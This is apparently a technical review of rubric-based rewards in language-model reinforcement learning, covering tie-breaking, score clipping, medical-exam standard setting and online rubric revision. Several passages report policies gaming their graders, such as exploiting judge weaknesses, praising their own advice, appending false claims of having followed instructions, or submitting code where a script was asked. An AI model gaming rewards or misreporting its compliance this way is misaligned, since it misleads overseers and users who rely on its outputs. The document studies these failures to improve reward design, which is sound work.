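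The direction of the adjudicator's corrections also matters. If adjudication can only raise a score, as with Pennsylvania's two highest scores, a policy gains by writing answers that split the graders. If the adjudicator is usually harsher than the graders, the policy gains by avoiding flags, which it can do by writing better answers or by exploiting weaknesses the graders share. A developer can check for both by comparing the average score of flagged responses before and after adjudication.

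Xu and colleagues escalate answers that are unlike the fast model's training data. This helps when a policy drifts, because new kinds of answers should trigger more reviews. But a long, fluent answer may resemble the training data and still contain the wrong dose. Familiar answers aren't escalated, so the fast model's biases on them also go uncorrected.

Some responses therefore need review whether or not they are flagged. One useful group is the responses with the highest rewards, which would include E. These have the most influence on the next update, and an exploit would show up among them first. *Accounting for nonsystematic error in performance ratings* also recommends checking extreme scores even when the raters agree.

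The other group is a random sample of the unflagged responses. If an expert reads 300 of them and finds no serious error, we can be 95% confident that the rate of such errors is below 1%. As the policy changes, the expert needs fresh samples, and the thresholds in *Trust or Escalate* would need new calibration data.

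## What should decide between responses with the same rubric total?

Responses A and B both have a rubric total of 0.5, although the expert rates B far higher. A cautious way to use the holistic verdict is only to break such ties. The rubric total then decides whenever two responses have different totals.

### Why yes-or-no criteria produce ties

A response can meet the four fever criteria in 16 combinations, but these give only 11 different totals. A response can score 0.5 by meeting only the urgent instruction criterion or by meeting all the others, which is why A and B tie. With ten equally weighted criteria, 1,024 combinations share 11 totals.

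Yes-or-no scoring also discards how confident the judge was. When Fan and colleagues had Mistral-7B grade sets of four answers on six criteria, its graded scores put 75.3% of the sets in exactly the right order. Reducing each score to a yes or no lowered this to 31.4%, partly because many answers then tied.

If all the responses in a GRPO group tie, every reward equals the group mean, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from them, whether the answers were all excellent or all dangerous. Strict gates and merging all the criteria into one group make such ties more common.

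A finer second score can break some ties. *ARBOR* (2026), which trains search agents, added rubric scores to a reward for the final answer. This created some variation in reward in 32% to 42% of the groups whose answers had all scored the same. The effect was largest in groups where every answer was wrong. This shows that the second score separates responses, but not that it ranks the better one higher.

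### A strict order of priority

In a lexicographic order, the holistic verdict counts only when the rubric totals are equal, just as a dictionary compares second letters only when the first letters match. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes the general principle that no gain on a lower priority can make up for a loss on a higher one.

A single number can express this order if the second measure is too small to bridge the smallest gap in the first. Fever totals move in steps of 0.1, so one suitable formula is

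$$\text{final score} = \text{rubric total} + 0.09 \times \text{holistic verdict}.$$

This gives A 0.518, B 0.581 and C 1.036. The tie-break puts B ahead of A, as the expert wanted, but C stays first because no verdict can reverse a difference in totals. The advantages are −0.84 for A, −0.57 for B and +1.41 for C, so training still discourages B, the expert's favourite.

The tie-breaking rule has more effect when another rule has already lowered C's score. Under the two hard vetoes, one for a missing urgent instruction and one for a buried one, B kept 0.5 while A and C both fell to zero. Breaking that tie by the expert's verdict puts C above A, which restores the expert's full order of B, C, A.

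Whether two totals tie exactly can depend on trivial choices. Had the rubric's author given the urgent instruction a weight of 4.9 instead of 5, A would have beaten B by 0.505 to 0.495, and the holistic verdict would not have counted. Treating totals within 0.05 of each other as tied avoids this but can produce a cycle. Suppose three responses have totals of 0.50, 0.54 and 0.58 and verdicts of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. The first beats the second and the second beats the third on the verdict, but the third beats the first on the total. Rounding all totals to fixed steps prevents cycles, although two nearly equal totals can still round to different values.

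### How much a tie-break recovers

The best measurement comes from ReVeR, a system that Liu and Wang (2026) describe in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*. One small model reads only the instruction and writes a rubric of hard rules, which a response meets or fails, and principles, which a judge scores from 0 to 100. The judge can run short programs to check things like word counts. The final score is

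$$S = h + \frac{\bar{p}}{101},$$

where $h$ is the number of hard rules that the response meets and $\bar{p}$ is its average score on the principles. The second term is at most 100/101, so perfect scores on every principle are worth slightly less than one hard rule.

On a collection of benchmarks where the preferred response in each pair is known, 41% to 42% of pairs tied on the hard rules. The average principle score favoured the preferred response in 58% to 59% of these ties, compared with the 50% expected from choosing at random. Across all pairs, using the principles to break ties therefore added about 3.5 percentage points of accuracy over random choice, roughly a sixth of the 21 or so points that a perfect tie-break would have added.

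That is a poor result, but tied pairs are probably harder than average, since pairs where one response breaks a clear rule have already been decided. On the instruction-following part of RubricBench, a benchmark with expert-written rubrics, ReVeR was right on 75.8% of the pairs decided by hard rules but only 43.4% of those decided by principles. The second figure comes from about 43 pairs, so the principles may have been no worse than chance there.

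Trying to eliminate ties can also damage the rubric. In another experiment, Liu and Wang trained the rubric writer with a reward given only when the preferred response scored strictly higher. Ties on the instruction-following prompts fell from 4.1% to 1.4%, but the accuracy of the final rankings hardly changed. The share of hard rules fell from 66.1% to 52.5%, and agreement with the experts' rubrics fell from 46.3 to 38.1 on a 100-point scale. The lost criteria included plain requirements, such as writing entirely in Spanish, while the new ones tended to name general qualities, such as accuracy.

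### Dual-center clipping

Fan and colleagues avoid most ties by keeping the judge's confidence in its answer on each criterion. The judge answers yes or no, and the score is the log probability of "yes" minus the log probability of "no". A score of 0 means the two answers are equally likely, and a large positive or negative score means the judge is sure. Adding these scores lets one extreme value outweigh several moderate ones. Converting them to probabilities instead leaves most so close to 0 or 1 that they hardly differ from yes-or-no verdicts.

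Dual-center clipping limits the extremes and keeps the differences in between:

1. Collect the scores of all responses to one prompt on all criteria, and sort them.
2. Try every way of splitting the sorted list into a low and a high cluster. Choose the split that puts the scores closest to the median of their own cluster, measured by the sum of the distances.
3. Use the two medians as limits. Raise any score below the lower median to that median, and reduce any score above the upper one.
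4. Average the clipped scores for each response, with weights if the rubric has them.

The best split of the invented scores for the fever responses separates the four negative scores, with a median of −5, from the eight positive ones, with a median of 5. Arrows mark the scores that clipping changes.

| Criterion (weight) | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent care (5) | −4 | 9 → 5 | 2 |
| Temperature (2) | 6 → 5 | −5 | 5 |
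| Fluids (2) | 5 | −6 → −5 | 6 → 5 |
| Warning signs (1) | 4 | −5 | 5 |
| **Average before clipping** | 0.6 | 1.8 | 3.7 |
| **Average after clipping** | 0.4 | 0.0 | 3.5 |

The tie is gone, but A now beats B because the judge was a little unsure that A lacked the urgent instruction, and clipping removed the credit for B's unusually clear instruction. If A's first score had been −5 instead of −4, its average would have been −0.1 and B would have won. The order of A and B depends on small differences in the judge's confidence, which are unrelated to why the expert prefers B.

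Fan and colleagues tested the method with two judges on two datasets. PointRubric has four responses per prompt, and RubricHub-6 has six responses and 16 criteria. Each figure is the percentage of prompts for which a method ranked every response correctly.

| Scores | Mistral-7B, PointRubric | Mistral-7B, RubricHub-6 | Qwen3.6-27B, PointRubric | Qwen3.6-27B, RubricHub-6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 31.4 | 2.3 | 62.8 | 17.2 |
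| Probability | 74.6 | 13.5 | 85.1 | 36.1 |
| Unclipped | 75.3 | 14.9 | 84.9 | 37.0 |
| Dual-center clipping | 77.2 | 16.1 | 85.4 | 42.1 |

Keeping graded scores accounts for most of the improvement, adding 13 to 44 points. Clipping adds another 0.5 to 5.1 points. The lower limit adds almost nothing, since clipping only from above ranked 1,004 of 1,964 sets correctly, compared with 1,007 for the full method.

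These tests count a response as better if it truly meets more criteria, and they ignore pairs that meet the same number. They therefore measure how well graded scores correct false ties and other errors in yes-or-no verdicts. They don't measure whether the method chooses well between two responses that deserve the same total.

Clipping made a larger difference in training. Fan and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on writing prompts and averaged three runs for each kind of score. The model scored 43.3 on WritingBench before training. Training with unclipped scores raised this to 45.8, with probabilities to 48.5, and with dual-center clipping to 52.2. The comparison has no run with yes-or-no scores, so we can't tell from it how much ties had held training back.

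### Three ways to break a tie

**A random choice** is unbiased, and no policy can learn to exploit it. It suits a one-off evaluation that needs a single winner. In training, it is worse than leaving the tie alone, which adds no noise. If all the totals in a group are equal, GRPO scales even tiny random tie-breakers up to full-sized advantages. These cancel out over many groups but add noise to each update.

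**A graded version of the same criteria** keeps the decision within the rubric and takes little extra work if the judge already reports probabilities. It can separate an answer that clearly gives the urgent instruction from one that only hints at it. But it still misses anything the rubric omits, and graded scores can also bunch together, as Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Their 8-billion-parameter judge was more accurate on fixed answers than a 1.7-billion-parameter one, yet it trained a weaker policy, with a final score of 0.506 against 0.643. In the eight groups they examined for each judge, the larger judge's rewards were nearly constant within every group.

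Another option is to use only the yes-or-no verdicts but consider which criteria each response met. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, treat criteria like exam questions of different difficulty and estimate the quality that best explains each response's pattern of passes and fails. Among pairs of responses with equal numbers of passes, one version of their model separated 83.3% in medicine and 39.3% in science. They assume that better responses are more likely to meet each criterion. That assumption doesn't fit the fever case, where the expert likes B best because it is short and direct.

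**A holistic verdict** can use information that the rubric lacks, so it is the only one of the three that could prefer B for the expert's reasons. *ConRub-Med* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tried it in medical training. Its rubric gives +1 for correct content, 0 for missing and −1 for wrong. An answer with two correct points and one error therefore ties with an answer that has one correct point and two omissions, although a doctor might find the first more dangerous.

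When all eight responses in a group have the same reward, Zhu and colleagues divide them into four random pairs. For each pair, a judge sees both responses and the criteria, and chooses the better response overall, based mainly on medical correctness. The judge then sees the pair in reverse order. If it picks the same response both times, the winner gets an advantage of +1 and the loser gets −1. Otherwise, both get zero.

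Adding this step raised the score on HealthBench-Hard from 36.4 to 39.0. The average over six medical tests rose only from 51.5 to 51.8, and one diagnostic test fell by 2.9 points. Some of these differences may be chance variation between runs. Each version had only one training run, and the score on the instruction-following test IFEval rose from 44.4 to 74.7, which is hard to attribute to a few broken ties. The step also doesn't help with a group like A, B and C, because it applies only when every response ties.

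### When every response meets every criterion

While totals differ, a policy gains little by pleasing the holistic judge. In the fever formula, even a perfect verdict adds only 0.09, less than the 0.1 for listing the warning signs. The protection disappears once every response in a group has a total of 1.0. If $v_i$ is the verdict on response *i*, its advantage becomes

$$A_i = \frac{(1 + 0.09\,v_i) - (1 + 0.09\,\bar{v})}{0.09 \times \text{std}(v)} = \frac{v_i - \bar{v}}{\text{std}(v)},$$

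where $\bar{v}$ is the average verdict in the group. The factor of 0.09 cancels. Making it smaller wouldn't help, because the policy now trains on the holistic verdict alone, exactly as it would under a full override.

Among answers that contain all four items, a good judge can favour those that open with the urgent instruction, so training finally discourages C's layout. But if the judge misses the wrong dose in response E, the same rule favours E over C by 0.9 to 0.4. The holistic verdict takes over automatically as the policy learns the rubric, whereas Weng and colleagues used a schedule to phase out their global score.

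A tie below full marks can be just as harmful. Response D, the polished answer that says to wait until morning, ties with B at 0.5, so the model judge's higher verdict puts D ahead.

In one of Liu and Wang's comparison runs, a policy learned to impress its judge, Rubric-ARM, which reads two responses side by side and picks a winner. Of the trained policy's 541 answers on IFEval, 56 ended with an explicit claim to have followed the instructions, compared with one before training. The share of prompts on which it followed all the instructions fell from 72.1% to 63.4%. Rubric-ARM decided every comparison in that run, but a holistic judge used only to break ties has the same power when the totals are equal.

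*EvoIdeator* (2026), which trains a model to propose research ideas, does the opposite and drops its secondary criteria once a response meets at least four of the five primary ones. This keeps the secondary criteria from dominating the score, but it also lets the policy score higher by failing primary criteria. A response that meets three primary and all four secondary criteria scores 7, while one that meets all five primary criteria scores only 5.

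A safer option is to leave full ties unbroken unless the judge has been reliable on recent answers of that kind. A developer can also scale down the advantages that come from the tie-break after GRPO has normalised them. The share of groups that the tie-break decides is also worth monitoring. If it rises from 5% to 60% during training, the holistic judge has become the main source of the reward, and its verdicts need the same checks as any override.

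## Should a conflict change the rubric instead of the score?

An override changes only response C's score, but the expert's objection applies to every answer that buries the urgent instruction. One can instead treat the conflict as evidence that the rubric is wrong, revise it, and grade all the answers again.

### A fifth criterion for the fever question

Suppose the rubric's author adds the criterion "the urgent instruction comes first". B meets it. C fails it, and so does A, which has no such instruction. The new totals depend on the weight, which is again invented:

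| Weight of the new criterion | A | B | C | Advantage of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (original rubric) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | +1.41 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 | +0.71 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 17 | 0.19 | 0.81 | 0.37 | −0.33 |
| Expert's holistic verdict | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.4 | −0.34 |

A weight of 5 would match the instruction's weight, but it only brings B level with C. With a weight of 10, the totals follow the expert's order, though training still doesn't discourage C. A weight of about 17 comes closest to the expert's verdicts, but it rests on one person's opinion of three answers and leaves the four original criteria with little more than a third of the marks between them.

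Changing the original weights could not have put B ahead of C, because C meets every criterion that B meets. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) uses similar algebra to infer weights from a person's preferences, turning each preference between two responses into an inequality. Preferring B to A, for instance, means the urgent instruction must outweigh the three lesser items combined. If no set of weights satisfies all the inequalities, no weighted sum of those criteria can express the person's preferences. The paper applied this method to up to eight comparisons from each of 80 evaluators, and concluded that weights which fit the comparisons still need a separate check.

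A policy can satisfy the new criterion by moving the instruction to C's first line and changing nothing else. The response then gets full marks however long it is. The expert might accept it, since a parent would see the instruction at once, but the rubric still has no criterion against padding.

### Borderline regression

Medical schools have an established way of using holistic verdicts to correct the standard that a checklist sets. It is called borderline regression, and it changes the pass mark while leaving the criteria alone. Yazbeck Karam, Park and colleagues, in *Evaluating the validity evidence of an OSCE*, applied it to 53 first-year students at the Lebanese American University. At the station where students examined a foot, it worked as follows:

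1. The examiner fills in a checklist for each student and also gives a global grade on a five-point scale, where 2 means borderline.
2. The exam's organisers plot every student as a point, with the global grade on the horizontal axis and the checklist score on the vertical axis.
3. They fit a straight line to the points by linear regression. Its height at each grade is the checklist score to expect from a student with that grade.
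4. They read off the height at the borderline grade. It was 72, so 72% became the pass mark.
5. They compare each student's checklist score with the pass mark. Three of the 53 students fell short.

The last step does not use the student's own global grade. A student with a borderline grade and a checklist score of 75 passes the station, while one with a good grade and a score of 70 fails. The examiners' overall judgment therefore sets the pass mark without overriding any one candidate's score. A single eccentric grade shifts the pass mark slightly for all candidates.

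The school had previously averaged the two measures, with 75% of the weight on the checklist, and used a fixed pass mark of 60%. Two students failed the history-taking station under that method, while ten failed it under borderline regression. Everyone passed the overall exam under both methods, because high scores at some stations offset low scores at others.

The history-taking station also had by far the weakest link between checklist and global grade, with an R² of 0.16 compared with 0.57 to 0.67 at the other stations. Yazbeck Karam and colleagues suggest that some students had collected marks for going through the steps without impressing the examiner. They recommend redesigning the station, with criteria that better match the students' level and more gradations on the checklist. Pell and colleagues also use such mismatches to identify stations with problems. In these cases, a conflict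 leads to a change in the rubric, although somebody still has to work out what to change.

### How far to trust the pass mark

Borderline regression treats the steps between grades as equal. McGown, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Is the assumption of equal distances between global assessment categories*, asked 117 examiners to place typical candidates on a scale from 0 (fail) to 1 (excellent). On average, the examiners put a borderline pass at 0.33, a clear pass at 0.55 and a good performance at 0.77. The step from fail to borderline was about 1.5 times as large as the others. The study covered 94 stations at one school. Correcting for the unequal steps raised the pass mark at all of them, but by only about 0.2 marks out of 24, and just one more of 1,191 students failed the exam.

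Small cohorts are a more practical problem, because a few unusual students can tilt the line. Recommended minimums range from 50 to 70 students, which may be too cautious. Homer, Fuller and Hallam (2020), in *Setting defensible standards in small cohort OSCEs*, examined three kinds of small exam and found problems at only 5% to 14% of stations. Those stations still need another way to set the pass mark, such as a panel that judges each item in advance.

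Errors in the global grades also flatten the line. If examiners sometimes give a low grade by mistake, some students with low grades will have done well on the checklist, which raises the average score at that end. The line always passes through the point for the average grade and average score, so a flatter line is higher at the borderline grade whenever that grade is below average. At the foot station, the average checklist score was 86.5 and the line rose by 8.33 points per grade. If it would have risen by 10 points per grade without examiner error, the pass mark should have been about 69 instead of 72.

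The British exam for international medical graduates provides large-scale evidence of this effect. Removing the estimated errors with a statistical model lowered the average pass mark across 442 exams from 46.8% to 43.7%, which raised the pass rate from 87.2% to 97.1% in a simplified calculation. The model can't capture every source of error, and the bias might go the other way in a different exam. But the result means that noisy holistic verdicts can make a standard stricter even if the examiners are no stricter on average.

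A recent variant uses a second point on the same line to define excellence. Lunn, Harrison and McLachlan (2026), in *Two-point regression standard setting*, applied it to ten exams with 1,531 students in total. Their university's usual score conversion rated an average of 47.0% of students "excellent", but those students' average global grade was only 2.13, on a scale where 2 means competent and 3 means exemplary. Setting the threshold for excellence at a grade of 2.25 reduced the share to 17.2% without changing who passed. At 2.5 the share was 5.0%, and at 3 only one student qualified.

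Lunn and colleagues warn that anyone who picks the threshold after the exam can choose how many top marks to award, so the organisers should fix it beforehand. They justify 2.25 partly by the national share of first-class degrees, which averaged 26.4%. The line converts a chosen grade into a checklist score, but choosing the grade still takes judgment.

None of this would change how a policy learns to answer the fever question, because C's total is still 1.0 and B's 0.5 whatever the pass mark. A reward that depended only on passing would be different, but it could not favour B over C either. Each training prompt also has its own rubric and perhaps 16 responses per pass, too few to fit a reliable line. In training, developers therefore revise the criteria instead.

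### New criteria from pairs of answers

Some faults appear only once training is under way. One example is self-praise, where the policy writes that its advice is the most relevant and the judge believes it. Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, look for such changes at every training step. Their method, OnlineRubrics, works like this:

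1. For each prompt, the current policy writes eight responses, and so does a comparison policy, which is either the initial model or the policy from the previous step.
2. A language model, o3-mini, compares the responses in pairs. It lists differences that the rubric does not cover and turns the useful ones into criteria with weights.
3. It merges duplicates, which leaves about eight new criteria.
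4. A judge grades the responses on the original and the new criteria together, and the policy is updated on the resulting totals.

The holistic signal is o3-mini's assessment of which differences matter, and no expert says which response is better. Under the instructions, criteria should separate helpful responses from those "gaming the system" and must be based on one of the two responses. One new criterion was that the response "avoids over-specification and over-enumeration", which C would fail.

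Rezaei and colleagues give a mathematical reason for adding criteria. They assume that true quality is also a weighted sum, and that the rubric simply lacks some of its terms. Let $g_U$ be the update that true quality would produce and $g_R$ the update that the rubric produces. Then

$$\lVert g_U - g_R \rVert \;\leq\; \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta \rVert^2} \;\times\; \lVert w_I \rVert_1.$$

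The square root measures how sensitive the probabilities of the policy's responses are to its parameters, and $\lVert w_I \rVert_1$ is the combined weight of the missing criteria. Adding a missing criterion reduces that weight and so tightens the limit on the error, but only if the criterion belongs in the rubric and has the right weight. A comparison of B and C could just as well produce a criterion for detailed explanations, which would move the rubric further from what the expert meant.

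They trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct on prompts with human-written rubrics and tested it on AlpacaEval, where a judge compares a model's answers with a reference model's. The second column corrects for the judge's preference for long answers.

| Reward used in training | Win rate | Win rate corrected for length |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 30.0 | 28.2 |
| Human-written rubrics | 46.4 | 28.0 |
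| The same, plus fixed general criteria | 44.4 | 30.3 |
| The same, plus criteria from single responses | 48.1 | 29.4 |
| OnlineRubrics, compared with the initial model | 54.0 | 31.5 |
| OnlineRubrics, compared with the previous step | 55.0 | 30.4 |

The raw gain over human-written rubrics is 7.6 to 8.6 points, but it falls to between 2.4 and 3.5 after correcting for length. With that correction, fixed general criteria do almost as well as the method's better-known variant, which had the 55.0% win rate. Training on the human-written rubrics alone produced no gain by this measure. Comparing pairs probably helps, but less than the headline figure suggests.

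### Searching the best-scoring answer for exploits

Li and colleagues object that comparing arbitrary pairs picks up incidental differences. Their method, CARE, compares only the policy's highest-scoring response with a reference answer, since that response is the most likely to exploit the rubric. Before training, GPT-4.1 is shown the rubric and writes the reference answers, and two other models check them.

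At each step, a judge looks for criteria that the top response satisfies only superficially. If it finds one, it either rewrites that criterion or adds a new one that forbids the exploit and so acts as a veto gate. If it finds no exploit, it turns the most important difference in quality into a new or stricter criterion. The holistic signal is the judge's comparison with GPT-4.1's answer.

In one case, a user wanted a script for a sports broadcast, but the rubric required only a script. The policy wrote Python code, which met the criterion. After comparing the code with the reference answer, the judge added a requirement that the answer be a broadcast script, not a program.

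For the fever question, CARE would examine C. Its criteria all have equal weight, so the scores depend heavily on how the judge classifies the problem. If the judge calls the buried instruction an exploit and adds the fifth criterion as a veto, B gets 0.4 and the others get 0. If it treats the placement as an ordinary difference in quality, the same criterion gives C 0.8 and A 0.6, and leaves B, the expert's favourite, last with 0.4.

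Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Base on about 9,000 general prompts and tested it on Arena-Hard 2.0 and on InfoBench, which checks whether answers follow detailed instructions.

| Reward used in training | Arena-Hard 2.0 | InfoBench |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 0.5 | 74.8 |
| Fixed rubric | 2.0 | 81.2 |
| OnlineRubrics | 3.2 | 79.0 |
| CARE, quality differences only | 9.3 | 81.1 |
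| CARE, exploits only | 5.3 | 82.9 |
| CARE, exploits only, no veto | 3.4 | 80.8 |
| CARE, exploits only, no reference answers | 4.4 | 77.4 |
| CARE | 10.7 | 83.9 |

The comparison with and without a veto is direct evidence that a veto can help, though the differences are small. The reference answers seem to matter more on InfoBench. They also make the judge more reliable at detecting exploits. Two models audited the judge's decisions, and both agreed with 95.2% of them when the judge had a reference answer and 65.3% when it did not. Decisions made without a reference answer would therefore be a poor basis for a veto.

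CARE also kept improving later in training. Its win rate against the GPT-4.1 answers rose from 24.0% at step 100 to 45.0% at step 300, averaged over three runs. With a fixed rubric, the win rate peaked around step 100 and then fell. The reference answers had shaped CARE's criteria, which favours it in this test, but its win rate against a model not used in training also rose, from 30% to 69%. CARE takes 41% more time per step.

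### Late revisions and crowded rubrics

In CARE, a revised rubric takes effect when the same prompt comes up again. With 9,000 prompts and 96 per step, that takes about 94 steps. The policy could therefore learn to bury its main point on thousands of prompts before any revision affected a reward. In the medical runs that *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports, most of the loss in appropriateness came within the first 50 steps.

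*EvoRubrics* (2026) makes the same criticism of methods that update rubrics once per pass, and trains the rubric-writing model and the policy together within each step. OnlineRubrics also adds its criteria before the update. Both methods shorten the delay, but a fault still has to appear in a response before anyone can write a criterion against it. Correcting one prompt's rubric also doesn't correct the rubrics for other prompts. For example, adding "The urgent instruction comes first" to the fever rubric doesn't change how answers to a question about chest pain are scored.

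Rules that apply to many prompts can help with that. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes how a system called DR Tulu keeps adding negative rules as new exploits appear during training. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs the rubrics before training starts, which avoids the delay for any fault its developers can provoke in advance.

Adding criteria has drawbacks too. In the fever rubric, eight new criteria with a weight of 2 each would reduce the urgent instruction's share of the weight from half to 19%, even if each were reasonable. Li and colleagues also argue that rubrics that only grow end up with conflicting criteria and become harder to apply accurately.

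*RARE* (2026) keeps the number of criteria and the maximum score fixed by replacing criteria that no longer distinguish the responses. This keeps the reward informative, but it could remove an essential criterion. If every response gives the urgent instruction, the criterion for it no longer distinguishes them. If that criterion were replaced, a later response could omit the instruction without losing marks.

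*Rubric Dropout* proposes ignoring a random selection of the criteria at each training step to discourage exploits without revising the rubric. The policy then never trains on the same set of criteria for long, which may make a particular criterion harder to exploit. But dropping criteria can't supply a missing one. C meets all four fever criteria, so it gets full marks whichever of them remain.

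### Rubrics that copy the judge's taste

A revision improves the rubric only if the holistic verdict behind it is right. OpenAI researchers have shown what a rubric can pick up from its source. Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, describe ARGO, which trains a model to write rubrics that reproduce the preferences of a reward model. (This is another name for a preference model.) Each round has four steps:

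1. The model writes several candidate rubrics.
2. A judge uses each rubric to compare pairs of answers, and the rubric's score depends on how closely the judge's probabilities match the reward model's.
3. Reinforcement learning makes rubrics like the high-scoring ones more likely.
4. A summary of what worked and what didn't goes into the instructions for the next round.

For ordinary chat users, the final rubrics were about 76% accurate on new pairs when trained on the reward model's preferences and about 64% accurate when trained on the users' own choices. Sodhi and colleagues think the reward model smooths out noise in those choices. But elsewhere they define accuracy as agreement with the reward model, and if they did so here, the comparison favours rubrics trained on its preferences. Either way, the figure measures how well a rubric imitates preferences, which may be mistaken.

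One learned rubric rewarded concrete results "even if minor inaccuracies", and the accompanying notes described a preference for accepting the user's premise and answering confidently. A rubric for web pages ranked visual layout above working functions, consistent with a reward model that had preferred a page with broken buttons. These rubrics accurately describe what the reward models favour, but using them as training standards would teach the policy the same faults.

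This could happen in the fever rubric with Response D, the polished answer that tells the parent to wait until morning. Suppose a model judge's verdicts lead to a new criterion for warm, confident presentation, with a weight of 5. D meets it, but B, which is blunt, does not. The two were tied at 0.5, but now D gets 0.67 and B gets 0.33. If the same judge had overridden scores instead, it would have misgraded only the answers it read, whereas even a better judge would repeat its mistake by applying the revised rubric.

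During training, ARGO's rubrics for a group of expert raters also lost most of the gates that capped the overall score when an answer enabled harm or invented a citation. Later versions dropped most of the weights too and left the judge to combine the criteria, which improved agreement with the reward model. This improvement is a reason to doubt that the caps described the reward model's preferences well, or that the judge applied them properly. It does not show that an answer that enables harm should be able to regain the lost marks on other criteria. An expert who revises the fever rubric has to decide that separately, because optimizing for agreement will remove any gate that reduces agreement.

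People can read a written rubric and remove what they don't want. Li and colleagues recommend human review before anyone uses CARE where the stakes are high, since its judge and reference answers may be biased. Sodhi and colleagues intend ARGO partly as a tool for finding such biases, but they have not yet trained a policy on an edited rubric. It is still unknown whether deleting the line about confident answers would make a model less overconfident, or whether the judge would keep rewarding confidence under another criterion.
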